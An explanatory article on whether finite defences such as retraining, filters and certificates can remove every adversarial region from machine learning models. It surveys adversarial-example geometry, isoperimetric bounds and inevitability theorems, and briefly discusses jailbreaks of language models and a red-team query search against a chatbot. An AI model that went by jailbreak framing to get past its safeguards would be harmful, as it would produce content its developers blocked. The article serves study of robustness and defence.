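# Whether finite defences can cover every adversarial region in machine learning systems

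## What adversarial regions, thresholds and finite defences are

Machine learning adjusts a function's parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples. The resulting model returns an output for every input of the right form, including many that don't closely resemble any example, and some of those outputs are wrong or harmful. Attackers can search for the inputs that produce them. Developers defend the model by retraining it, putting filters around it, or proving that certain inputs are safe. Researchers in geometry, logic, cryptography and software verification have asked whether a finite set of such defences can leave attackers no such inputs to find. Their answers conflict partly because they use "finite" and "cover" in different senses.

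### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of pixel values and returns a label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started from pictures that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would alter the label. The resulting pictures looked the same to a person, but AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs adversarial examples. Most accounts repeat the example of a panda photograph. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that a classifier labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after a slight change to the pixels, labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

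An example is adversarial because someone designed it to cause a mistake, whether or not a person can see the alteration. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) corrects the common misunderstanding that the alteration must be invisible.

A language model writes a reply to a text called the prompt. Developers train it to refuse some requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the safeguards and draws out harmful content. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to build explosives, but explain it when someone words the request differently.

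Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* why jailbreaks are harder to define than adversarial images. An attacker on an image classifier has to stay close to a given picture, because replacing a cat with a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. A jailbreaker can send any text, because a harmful reply is unwelcome whatever the prompt was. Success is also harder to determine, because "harmful" has no formal definition, whereas anyone can compare two labels. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and many of these judges count every reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, including harmless ones.

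### Harm scores, thresholds and basins

A harm score f(x) measures how wrong or harmful the model's output on input x is. For a classifier, it can be the probability the model gives to the most likely wrong label minus the probability it gives to the right one. For a language model, it is usually a judge's rating between 0 and 1. An output counts as a failure when its score is above the threshold τ, and the adversarial region is the set of inputs whose scores are above τ. A basin is one connected piece of that region.

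All of this fits on a made-up curve with a single number as input:

f(x) = 6.75 · x² · (1 − x), for x between 0 and 1, with τ = 0.625.

The score starts at 0, climbs to 1 at x = 2/3 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. It rises above the threshold near x = 0.389 and drops below it near x = 0.881. The inputs between these two points form the adversarial region, a single basin about 0.49 wide. A curve with two humps above the threshold and a dip below it between them would have two basins.

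The margin at a point is the distance between its score and the threshold, so the margin at the top of the curve is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. The Lipschitz constant L is the most the score can change per unit of distance between inputs. This curve is steepest at its right-hand end, where it falls at a rate of 6.75, so L = 6.75.

Measure is the size of a set of inputs, and it depends on how one weights them. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the basin has measure 0.49. If users never send inputs above 0.3, the basin has measure zero under the distribution of users' inputs, but an attacker can still reach it by sending 0.5.

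The literature is ambiguous about what counts as a failure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) distinguishes searching for a nearby input where the prediction changes from searching for an input in the error region, where the output differs from the truth. These two definitions give different results near a real border between classes. A model that sorts numbers perfectly into positive and negative changes its prediction between 0.01 and −0.01, so under the first definition 0.01 has an adversarial example nearby, even though the model never errs. A harm score measures error, so it matches the second definition.

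### Why a basin of a continuous score has volume

Suppose that f is continuous, meaning that small enough changes in the input make only small changes in the score, and that some input p fails, with f(p) above τ. Every input close enough to p has a score that differs from f(p) by less than the gap between f(p) and τ, so it fails too. These failing inputs include a ball around p, which has positive volume. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) states this for any measure that gives a positive size to every non-empty open set (roughly, every set that contains a small ball around each of its points).

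The Lipschitz constant tells how large the ball must be. Write f(p) = τ + m, where m is the margin. At distance d from p the score can have dropped by at most L·d, so

f(x) ≥ τ + m − L·d,

and this stays above τ as long as d is smaller than m/L. Every input closer to p than m/L therefore fails too. At the top of the example curve the radius is 0.375 / 6.75, or about 0.056, so the inputs from 0.611 to 0.722 must all fail. The real basin is much wider and extends about 0.28 to the left of the peak and 0.21 to the right. The formula undershoots because it assumes the steepest slope on the whole curve, while near its top the curve is almost flat.

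That caution can make the guarantee very weak for real networks. Szegedy and colleagues bounded AlexNet's Lipschitz constant by multiplying bounds for its individual layers. The bounds for the eight main layers run from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. With that constant, a margin of 0.375 would guarantee a radius of less than a millionth. They note that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out.

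High dimension shrinks the guaranteed volume further, because the volume of a ball scales as its radius raised to the number of dimensions. A small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. A ball of radius 0.056 takes up less than one part in 10^984 of the space of such pictures. Knowing that the ball has positive volume therefore tells us almost nothing about how often anyone would land in it by accident.

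The result rules out adversarial examples that are distributed like the rational numbers. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that they might be, which would make them extremely improbable yet dense, so that one lies beside virtually every test case. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated the idea with a classifier that sorts irrational numbers correctly into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost surely irrational, so tests find no errors, even though errors lie arbitrarily close to every input. A continuous harm score cannot behave like this, because if a rational number scored above the threshold, irrational numbers close enough to it would too.

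Experiments on image networks also indicate that many failures occupy regions of some size. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added random noise to each image a hundred times at each of several strengths, and recorded the labels. To leave the adversarial regions completely, they had to add noise considerably stronger than the distortion used to make the adversarial images. Labels were still less stable under noise in these regions than around the original, correctly classified images.

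The argument needs an extra step for language models because prompts are strings of discrete tokens, so no prompt has others arbitrarily close to it. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives each prompt numerical coordinates and uses the terms "continuity" and "basin" only for the space of those coordinates. A ball in that space covers only the actual prompts whose coordinates fall inside it, and the prompts' scores vary smoothly only if the coordinates capture what makes a prompt harmful.

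### Kinds of defence, and what is finite about them

Any defence that runs on a computer has a finite description, which can be a list of rules that each deal with one input or a general rule that applies to infinitely many. On the example curve, a list of banned numbers removes none of the basin's length, however long the list, because finitely many points have no length. The short rule "reject everything above 0.3" removes the whole basin, but it also rejects safe inputs on both sides.

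A finite defence can easily cover every adversarial region by making the model refuse every request, but the model is then useless. Impossibility results therefore have to include a second requirement, typically that the defence leave safe inputs alone or admit every safe program.

The number of separate failures is another reason not to treat them one at a time. *Multi-attacks* (2023) uses what it calls a simple toy theory to estimate that around 10^100 distinct regions, each with its own confident label, surround every image. The estimate is rough, but that is too many regions for any defence that lists them individually instead of applying a general rule.

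The main kinds of defence differ in what they change and in where the finiteness lies:

- Retraining changes the model and with it the harm score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples that they kept generating afresh, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The training used finitely many examples, but the resulting parameters fix the output on every possible input. Finiteness alone does not explain the remaining 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a large enough network can represent a function that resists these perturbations; nothing guarantees that training will find it.
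- An input filter inspects the prompt and an output filter inspects the reply, and either can block. A blocklist of phrases is a finite set of rules. A classifier that developers have trained to spot harmful text is a finite description that gives a verdict on any text.
- A wrapper rewrites an input before the model sees it, for instance by paraphrasing. It is utility-preserving if it leaves every safe input unchanged. Its program is finite and its domain is the whole input space.
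- A certificate is finite evidence, which a procedure that always stops can check, that a claim about a model holds. It repairs nothing by itself, but it can show that a region contains no failures. The radius argument works in reverse here: if the score at p lies m below the threshold, every input within m/L of p is safe. With m = 0.375 and L = 6.75, nine evenly spaced checks of that kind would cover the interval from 0 to 1. The same grid in 784 dimensions needs 9^784 checks, about 10^748, which is finite and out of the question.
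- Limits on what a program may do matter for AI agents, which act by running code. A gatekeeper decides which programs may run, and the rulebook it applies is finite while the possible programs are infinite in number. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) takes its title from that mismatch.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses "guardrails" for measures from several of these groups, including training-data cleaning and safety classifiers. He takes his sense of "finite" from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns finite sets of rules for proving mathematical statements.

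### Four meanings of "cover"

*Full coverage* means that no input fails. On the example curve, a defence would have to bring the peak down to 0.625 or lower. One counterexample refutes a claim of full coverage, however improbable the input. Bhatt and colleagues define a "complete defence" slightly more strictly. It must leave every score strictly below the threshold τ, so an input that scores exactly τ defeats it.

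*Local coverage* means that no failing input exists near ordinary ones. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) gives the standard definition, in which a point of some class has an ε-adversarial example if the classifier gives a different label to a point within distance ε of it. A claim of local coverage must specify ε, the ordinary inputs and the distance measure, since limiting how many pixels change permits quite different attacks from limiting how much each one changes. Local coverage can leave a basin untouched. If ordinary inputs on the example curve lie between 0 and 0.3, nothing within 0.08 of them fails, but the basin that starts at 0.389 remains. Rando and colleagues regard robustness near given images as necessary but insufficient for security, and see no meaningful counterpart for jailbreaks, where the attacker has no starting image to stay close to.

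*Coverage in measure* means that the failing set has probability at most a stated δ under a stated distribution. A developer who reports that one conversation in a million goes wrong is making this kind of claim. The claim can be true even if local coverage fails completely, as in the guess that errors are improbable but dense. If the score is continuous and the distribution gives some probability to every ball of inputs, however, δ = 0 means that no input fails, because any failing input would be surrounded by a ball of failing inputs with positive probability. Rando and colleagues think that developers may well be making progress against average-case failures but have barely improved the worst case.

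*Coverage at a cost* means that nobody can find a failing input with less than a stated amount of work, measured for example in queries or computing time. Munshi and colleagues ran 15,000 queries on GPT-5-Mini, a model from OpenAI, and found no reply that scored above their threshold of 0.5. That result is equally consistent with a model that has no basins and one whose basins the search missed. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, 15,000 random guesses would have roughly one chance in a hundred million of hitting a ball of radius 0.056.

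A directed search is far better than random guessing at finding adversarial inputs. Szegedy and colleagues found distortions of handwritten digits that reduced one network's accuracy to zero, while the network still classified half the digits correctly under random noise about sixteen times as strong. Any claim about how hard adversarial inputs are to find therefore has to include the search method as well as the budget.

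## Two concentric spheres: how rare errors stay close to every input

An error rate measures the size of an adversarial region but not its distance from ordinary inputs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built an artificial task in which they could estimate both. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Adversarial Spheres*, after the shape of the data.

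### The task and the errors

The inputs are points in 500 dimensions. Half are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and half over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point comes from. Checking whether the point's distance from the centre is above or below 1.15 solves the task perfectly, so the researchers knew the right answer for every point. They could also draw as many new points as they liked.

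The network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and was trained on 50 million points. It made no mistakes on 10 million new points from each sphere. With no errors in 20 million trials, its true error rate is unlikely to be above about 1.5 in 10 million, though it may not be zero.

Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors deliberately. They started from a random point, took a small step in the direction that most increased the network's loss (the penalty that training minimises), and rescaled the result to put it back on the same sphere. They repeated this until the network gave a wrong answer or they had taken 1,000 steps. On the inner sphere, the errors they found were on average 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The search doesn't always find the nearest error, so the average distance to the nearest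 error may be even smaller.

Every step ended on the sphere, so these misclassified inputs could have come from the data distribution. This counts against a general explanation that adversarial examples arise only on inputs unlike a model's training data.

With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search eventually found no errors, though this doesn't prove there were none. The average distance from an input to the nearest error found settled around 0.7 at 100 dimensions and at 0.18 at 500.

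### How a model can be almost always right and wrong nearby

To see what was going on inside a model, Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose decision they could write down. After a rotation of the input, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "outer sphere" if the sum exceeds 1. The z's are the coordinates of the rotated input and the α's are what the network has learned. It is right on every point if and only if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1.

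On the inner sphere the squared coordinates add up to 1, and for a typical point each is about 1/500. The sum weighted by the α's is then close to their average, so errors in individual α's can cancel out. Suppose α₁ is 5 and all the others are 0.79. A typical inner point gets a sum of about 0.8 and the right answer. The sum passes 1, giving the wrong answer, only when z₁ is beyond about 0.22 in either direction. This happens for fewer than one point in a million, because a single coordinate of a random point is usually within 0.05 or so of zero. But an attacker can cause an error by moving a typical point only about 0.2 along that axis.

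The trained networks behaved this way. After training on a million points, the simple network made no errors on 20 million test points, yet most of its α's were outside the permitted range. (The paper gives 325 of 500 outside the range and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ in one place, but 394 and 10⁻¹¹ in another.) After training on 50 million points, all 500 α's were within the range and no adversarial examples remained. Full coverage is therefore possible on this task, and ordinary training sometimes achieves it.

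Further training can also make the network lose a perfect solution. When the researchers started from one and kept training, the network's average loss fell while its worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps they could again find adversarial examples. The training objective rewards confidence on typical points, so the loss can improve even as the network starts to misclassify points that almost never come up. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) instead builds a near-perfect robust classifier for the same spheres from the distances between points, since two random points on the inner sphere are almost always closer together than two on the outer one.

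### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The cancelling α's explain one network. A theorem about volume explains why no rearrangement of the errors would have put them far away. It is easiest to state for inputs whose coordinates are independent standard normal numbers, a distribution called the standard Gaussian. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. If a set of inputs has measure μ under this distribution, then the set of all points within distance ε of it has measure at least

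Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε).

This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. It holds for any model and for a set with any shape and any number of pieces.

Half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, are the extreme case. The half-space where the first coordinate exceeds t has measure μ = Φ(−t), so Φ⁻¹(μ) = −t. Enlarging it by ε moves the boundary to t − ε, and the new measure is Φ(−t + ε), which is exactly the bound. Every other shape of the same measure grows at least as fast, because its boundary, weighted by how likely inputs are to fall there, is at least as large. For instance, if the same measure is split between two half-spaces on opposite sides of the origin, the errors have two boundaries, and more inputs lie within ε of an error.

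Setting the bound equal to one half shows that the greatest possible median distance from a random input to the set is −Φ⁻¹(μ). *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the inequality in this form.

Gilmer and colleagues prove a similar result for the spheres from an older theorem, in which the extreme set is a cap, the part of the sphere that a half-space cuts off. The greatest possible average distance to an error is then roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate and n is the dimension. If a model errs on one inner point in 10 million, this comes to 5.2/√500, or 0.23, slightly more than the 0.18 the researchers measured. The theorem alone doesn't imply that the distance must be as small as 0.18, because nobody knows the network's true error rate, and the distance could be larger if the rate were lower. But the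 researchers also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and whenever they could measure both the error rate and the distance, the distance was close to the maximum for that error rate.

The cap is close to so many points because, in high dimensions, almost all of a sphere lies near any given equator. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin give a short proof in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and a non-negative quantity can only rarely exceed a large multiple of its average. With n = 500, at least 95% of points must lie within 0.22 of the plane through any given equator. A cap that starts a little above the equator can therefore have tiny measure and still be close to nearly every point.

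### A worked example in 784 dimensions

If the 784 pixel values of a small greyscale picture were independent standard normal numbers, a typical picture would have length √784 = 28, and two typical pictures would be about 40 apart. The inequality then gives the following limits.

| Measure of the errors | Greatest possible median distance to an error | As a share of a typical input's length |
|---|---|---|
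| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 17% |
| 10⁻¹² | 7.03 | 25% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 14 | 50% |

If a model errs on one random input in a million, at least half of all inputs have an error within 4.75. Nearly 99% have one within 7, because enlarging the error set by that distance gives a measure of at least Φ(2.25). Making errors a million times rarer raises the upper bound on the median distance to an error only from 4.75 to 7.03. To guarantee that half of the inputs have no error closer than 14, a developer would need an error measure near 10⁻⁴⁴, which nobody could confirm by testing random inputs.

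In the same example, a ball of errors around the origin with measure 10⁻⁶ would have a radius of about 24.7, so it would be only 3.3 from a typical input. Two half-spaces on opposite sides, each with half that measure, would be at a median distance of 4.2. Spreading a fixed amount of error over more places doesn't put it further from the inputs than a single half-space.

The limit of 4.75 does not depend on the dimension n, while the length of a typical input grows as √n. An error 4.75 away would be remote in three dimensions, where typical inputs have a length of less than 2, but in 784 dimensions the same distance is a modest change.

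### Removing basins one at a time

Suppose that the errors, with total measure μ = 10⁻⁶, form a million basins of measure 10⁻¹² each, and that a developer repairs them one at a time without creating new ones. After half a million repairs, the greatest possible median distance from an input to the nearest error has risen from 4.75 to 4.89. After 990,000 repairs, it is 5.61. When only one basin is left, at least half of all inputs are still within 7.03 of it. The inequality stops limiting this distance only after the final repair, when μ is zero.

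The repairs make accidental failures a million times rarer, which improves coverage in measure. They may also improve local coverage, because the inequality gives only an upper limit on the distance to errors, and a poor model's errors may start out much closer than that. But for Gaussian inputs, piecemeal removal can't push the remaining errors far away while a measurable amount of error is left. The inequality also doesn't show how hard the last basin would be to find, so it doesn't settle whether coverage at a cost is achievable.

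A general rule, such as comparing a point's length with 1.15, avoids this difficulty, but nobody has such a rule for photographs.

### From Gaussian inputs to photographs

Real pictures aren't Gaussian, and Gilmer and colleagues checked how much this matters on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors by cutting off 1% of the digits along the direction in which digits vary most, and the average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, so the error rate alone can't explain why its errors were so close. A network trained on adversarial examples had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but an estimated distance of 5.0. On digits, unlike on the spheres, developers can therefore move errors much farther away without making them rarer.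 A related theorem covers every classifier under broader conditions on the data, but whether real images meet those conditions is a separate question.

Ford and colleagues found a setting with real images where the inequality applies exactly. They added Gaussian noise to one photograph many times, so the noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution whatever the distribution of photographs is. If a classifier errs on a share μ of the copies and σ is the noise strength per pixel value, the median distance from a copy to an error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For the five models they tested, the measured distances were already close to this limit. The result concerns the noisy copies. It holds exactly for the clean photograph only if the boundary of the error region is flat.

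Their measurements suggest that a flat boundary is often a fair approximation. If the boundary is flat, an error rate of 1% under noise of strength 0.1 puts the nearest error 0.23 from the clean image. In a small colour picture with 3,072 values, noise of that strength moves the image by about 5.5, more than twenty times as far. In two-dimensional slices they drew through the input space, an error found by random noise and one found by a directed attack lay in the same region of errors.

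### Random noise against directed attacks

The inequality implies that errors are close when noise causes them often, but they can also be close when noise causes few or none. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured how close they can be in such cases in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*.

For each correctly classified image, they computed the direction that most increased the network's loss, tried 256 step sizes along it, and recorded the smallest that changed the label. For each image whose label changed, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations, drawn from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that smallest step. An image failed this random test if any of the perturbations changed its label.

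They trained networks to tell two classes apart in three collections of small images: CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and German traffic signs. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they used the existing networks ResNet50 and VGG19. The figures below are for test images, and those for the three small collections are medians over several pairs of classes.

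| Images | Attack succeeds | Of these, any of 2,000 random perturbations succeeds at 2 times the size | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | virtually none | virtually none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | virtually none | virtually none | 1.4% |

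Nearly all the ImageNet photographs had an adversarial example nearby, but only about half of the clothing images did. The attack follows a single direction, so a stronger one might have succeeded more often. Random perturbations of twice the size almost never changed the label in any of the collections. At ten times the size, they changed the label for many of the small images, but usually in only a few of the 2,000 trials. The label changed in 4 trials for one picture of an aeroplane that failed the test, and in 83 for one picture of a cat.

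This happens for the same geometric reason as on the spheres. A random perturbation in n dimensions spreads its length over all of them, so it moves the image in any one chosen direction by only about 1/√n of its length. The ImageNet inputs have 150,528 values, so √n is about 388. A random perturbation ten times as long as the attack therefore typically moves the image only about 2.6% as far in the attack's direction as the attack does.

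Sutton and colleagues turn this into a bound. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance ε from the image, a random point from a ball of radius δ around the image crosses it with probability at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072 and δ ten times ε, this is about one in 10 million. With 2,000 tries per image, no more than about one image in 5,000 should fail, but 40.6% did, so the flat model greatly underestimates failures under noise of this size. Real boundaries may curve towards the image in other directions, or the attack may have overestimated the distance to the nearest error. An actual distance of around 0.6ε would be enough to produce a failure rate that high. The bound explains why random search does so badly, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often the search will find an error.

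A gap between the data and the boundary makes the errors hard to find with random perturbations. Sutton and colleagues also analysed two classes that each fill half of a ball, with the flat faces towards each other. When the faces touch, many points lie so close to the boundary that random perturbations change labels at roughly the same rate in any dimension. With any fixed gap between the faces, that rate falls exponentially as the dimension grows, but a directed step only slightly longer than half the gap still changes the label of most points.

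Passing a random trial is therefore very weak evidence of local coverage. With ResNet50, 97.5% of the photographs that the attack had defeated would have passed the trial of 2,000 random perturbations at ten times the attack's size. Random sampling can reliably estimate how often a given kind of noise causes failures, and 2,000 samples without a failure make a failure rate above 0.15% unlikely. This measures the size of the adversarial region under the sampled distribution, but to learn how close the region is to the input, a tester has to search for it or prove a bound.

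Training with noise was also a disappointing defence. When Sutton and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 images during training, most images could still be attacked, and the strongest noise greatly reduced the networks' accuracy. Ford and colleagues had somewhat better results with Gaussian noise, which moderately improved robustness to small directed perturbations, though less than training on adversarial examples did.

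## The theorem that adversarial examples are inevitable, and whether real data meet its conditions

The Gaussian inequality limits the distance to errors that already exist. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues prove a theorem that doesn't assume any errors. If the members of a class are spread out enough, most of them lie close to an input that any given classifier labels differently. Whether this applies to photographs depends on how spread out they are, which several groups have since tried to find out.

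### The theorem on the sphere

Let the inputs be points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Each class has a density, which describes how likely its members are to fall in each part of the sphere. A classifier is any rule that gives every point exactly one label. Choose a class c whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere (at most one class can fail this condition), and draw a random member x. Then with probability at least

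1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

either the classifier mislabels x, or some point within distance ε of x has a label other than c.

Here ε is how far an attacker may move the input, measured along the sphere's surface. The factor √(π/8), about 0.63, comes from a bound on how much of a sphere lies further than ε from a given half of it. V_c is the class's greatest density relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. It is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole sphere, 2 for a class spread evenly over half of it, and at least 1,000 for a class that occupies only a thousandth of it.

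In 500 dimensions, two random points are typically about 1.57 apart along the surface. With V_c = 2, at least 89% of the class is either already mislabelled or has a differently labelled point within 0.1. Within 0.2, the figure is above 99.99%. The guarantee weakens as the class becomes more concentrated. It disappears at a distance of 0.1 once V_c exceeds about 19, and at 0.2 once V_c exceeds about 34,000.

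The proof takes four steps:

1. The classifier gives the label c to at most half of the sphere, so the other labels cover at least half.
2. Enlarge the part with other labels by ε in every direction. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, it grows at least as much as a half-sphere would, so it now covers all but a share √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
3. A member of the class is safe only if it lies in the small remainder. Anywhere else, it either has the wrong label already or is within ε of one.
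4. The class might be crowded into that remainder, but its probability of falling there is at most V_c times the remainder's share of the sphere. Subtracting this from 1 gives the theorem.

### Why more layers of defence don't help

None of these steps depends on how the classifier works or on the shape of its regions. A developer might retrain a network, put a denoiser in front of it, combine its output with those of ten other networks and add a rule for known attacks. The combined system still gives each input one label, so the theorem applies to it as it would to a single network. Adding a defence can change the regions but not the bound. A defence that makes random choices is a different classifier on each run, and the bound holds for each run, although the nearby input that fools it may change.

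A filter that rejects inputs adds one more label to the classifier. Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier could avoid wrong answers by labelling most of the input space "I don't know". An attacker could still make it useless by pushing ordinary images into that region.

### The cube, and how strict the density condition is

Images fit better in a cube, with each of the n pixel values between 0 and 1. For straight-line distance the probability becomes at least

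1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U_c is the greatest density of the class and an even spread over the whole cube has U_c = 1. The theorem as printed has −2πε² in the exponent, but its proof gives −πε². Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected the misprint.

The second step of the proof has to change for a cube, where no single kind of shape grows most slowly. Shafahi and colleagues start from a Gaussian point and replace each coordinate z with Φ(z), which turns the normal distribution into a uniform one. Since Φ is never steeper than 1/√(2π), this shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. The Gaussian inequality therefore holds in the cube with 2.5ε in place of ε. For a class with U_c = 2, at least 98.6% of members are mislabelled or have a differently labelled point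 within distance 1. For comparison, two random points in a 784-dimensional cube are about 11.4 apart.

The condition on U_c is much stricter than it looks. If all the images of a class lie in a region of volume v, then U_c is at least 1/v. Suppose that each pixel of a 28 by 28 image varies over only 96% of the range from 0 to 1. The region then has a volume of 0.96^784, so U_c is at least about 8 × 10^13, and the theorem gives no guarantee for ε = 3. If each pixel varies over only half of the range, the theorem gives a guarantee only once ε reaches about 13, although two random images from that region are typically 5.7 apart.

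In a collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are almost always black. A pixel that never varies makes U_c infinite. Shafahi and colleagues answer that one can add a little random noise to each pixel, which gives the data some volume, and then attack the noisy data. U_c is then finite but can still be enormous. Noise of up to 0.1 in either direction around a single image has a density of about 10^548.

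The result also depends on what the attacker may change. If the attacker may alter a limited number of values by any amount, altering 950 of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph is enough for the theorem to guarantee adversarial examples for 99% of a class with U_c = 2. Experiments more often let the attacker alter every value by at most 8/255, and the theorem then guarantees them for only about 6% of the same class. A better proof couldn't raise this figure much, because there are classifiers whose answer such an attacker can change for only about 6% of evenly spread images. One example is a classifier that checks only whether one chosen pixel is brighter than 0.5. The attacker can change its answer only when that pixel is already within 8/255 of 0.5.

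Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to attackers who want one particular wrong label. If that label covers at least a thousandth of the cube, the distance needed to reach it exceeds the original bound by at most about 1.5, in any number of dimensions. Their result requires the same limit on density.

### Is dimension the cause?

The theorem might suggest that images with more pixels are easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by enlarging MNIST digits to 56 or 112 pixels a side, replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones so that the images gained no content. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way were far easier to fool on the enlarged digits.

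They also proved that this weakness is avoidable. A classifier for doubled digits can average each block back into one pixel and pass the result to a classifier for small digits. Averaging turns a change of length 2ε in the large picture into a change of at most ε in the small one. So if some classifier withstands changes of length ε on small digits, another withstands changes of length 2ε on doubled ones. Doubling a digit also doubles its length as a vector, so the best achievable robustness relative to the picture's length stays the same. In the theorem's terms, U_c grows exactly as fast as the exponential shrinks. As this predicts, each doubling of the side doubled the size of the changes that classifiers trained on adversarial examples withstood.

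Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56 by 56 digits, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the photographs' complexity, arguing that neighbouring pixels are less closely related than in the digits, so the classes are more spread out and U_c is smaller. That is plausible, but they didn't measure U_c for either collection, and attacks on individual networks can't be used to tell how much of the difference would remain for every possible classifier. They call the question in their title ill-posed, since the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance measure.

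### Data that can escape the theorem

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objected that the argument fails if natural images lie far from every class boundary. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) worked out the conditions data must meet for a robust classifier to exist.

If a classifier labels nearly all members of a class correctly, and moving them by up to ε doesn't change their label, those members must lie at least ε inside the region with that label. In high dimensions, removing a thin outer layer from a region removes almost all of its volume. A ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions keeps only about one part in 10^36 of its volume when its radius shrinks to 0.9. A classifier can therefore protect a class only if nearly all of its members fit into a tiny volume, at most a constant times exp(−nε), where n is the number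 of dimensions. Pal and colleagues call such data concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call them localised, to avoid confusion with the concentration of measure that the impossibility theorems rely on.

Localisation isn't enough for robustness, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class must have a set that contains all but a share δ of its members, and at most a share γ of its members may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier that gives each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set then fails on at most a share δ + γ of inputs under attacks of size ε.

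Their example places one class within 0.1 of a pole of the sphere, with members equally likely to be at any distance from the pole up to 0.1. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class's density has no upper limit near the pole, so V_c is infinite and the sphere theorem gives no guarantee for that class. A flat cut separates the two classes robustly. In 500 dimensions, a cut 0.7 from the pole would protect almost every point of both classes against moves of up to 0.6, because nearly all of the second class lies close to the equator. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives a useful guarantee only for spread-out classes.

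Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how localised real images are, using photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 kinds of food, and pictures from ten image generators. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and expressed its volume as exp(−λn). For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96.

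With λ = 0.80, the cube theorem guarantees adversarial examples only once the attacker's mean squared change per value reaches about 0.25, a typical change of half the brightness range. The attacks in their experiments typically needed a mean squared change between a millionth and a ten-thousandth. The values of λ are rough because each class had too few original images, so they had to generate at least 30,000 altered copies per class. But λ would have to be wrong by more than a factor of a thousand for the guarantee to apply to changes this small. They couldn't test the separation condition, which they consider generally intractable for real images.

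### Measuring how fast errors spread through real data

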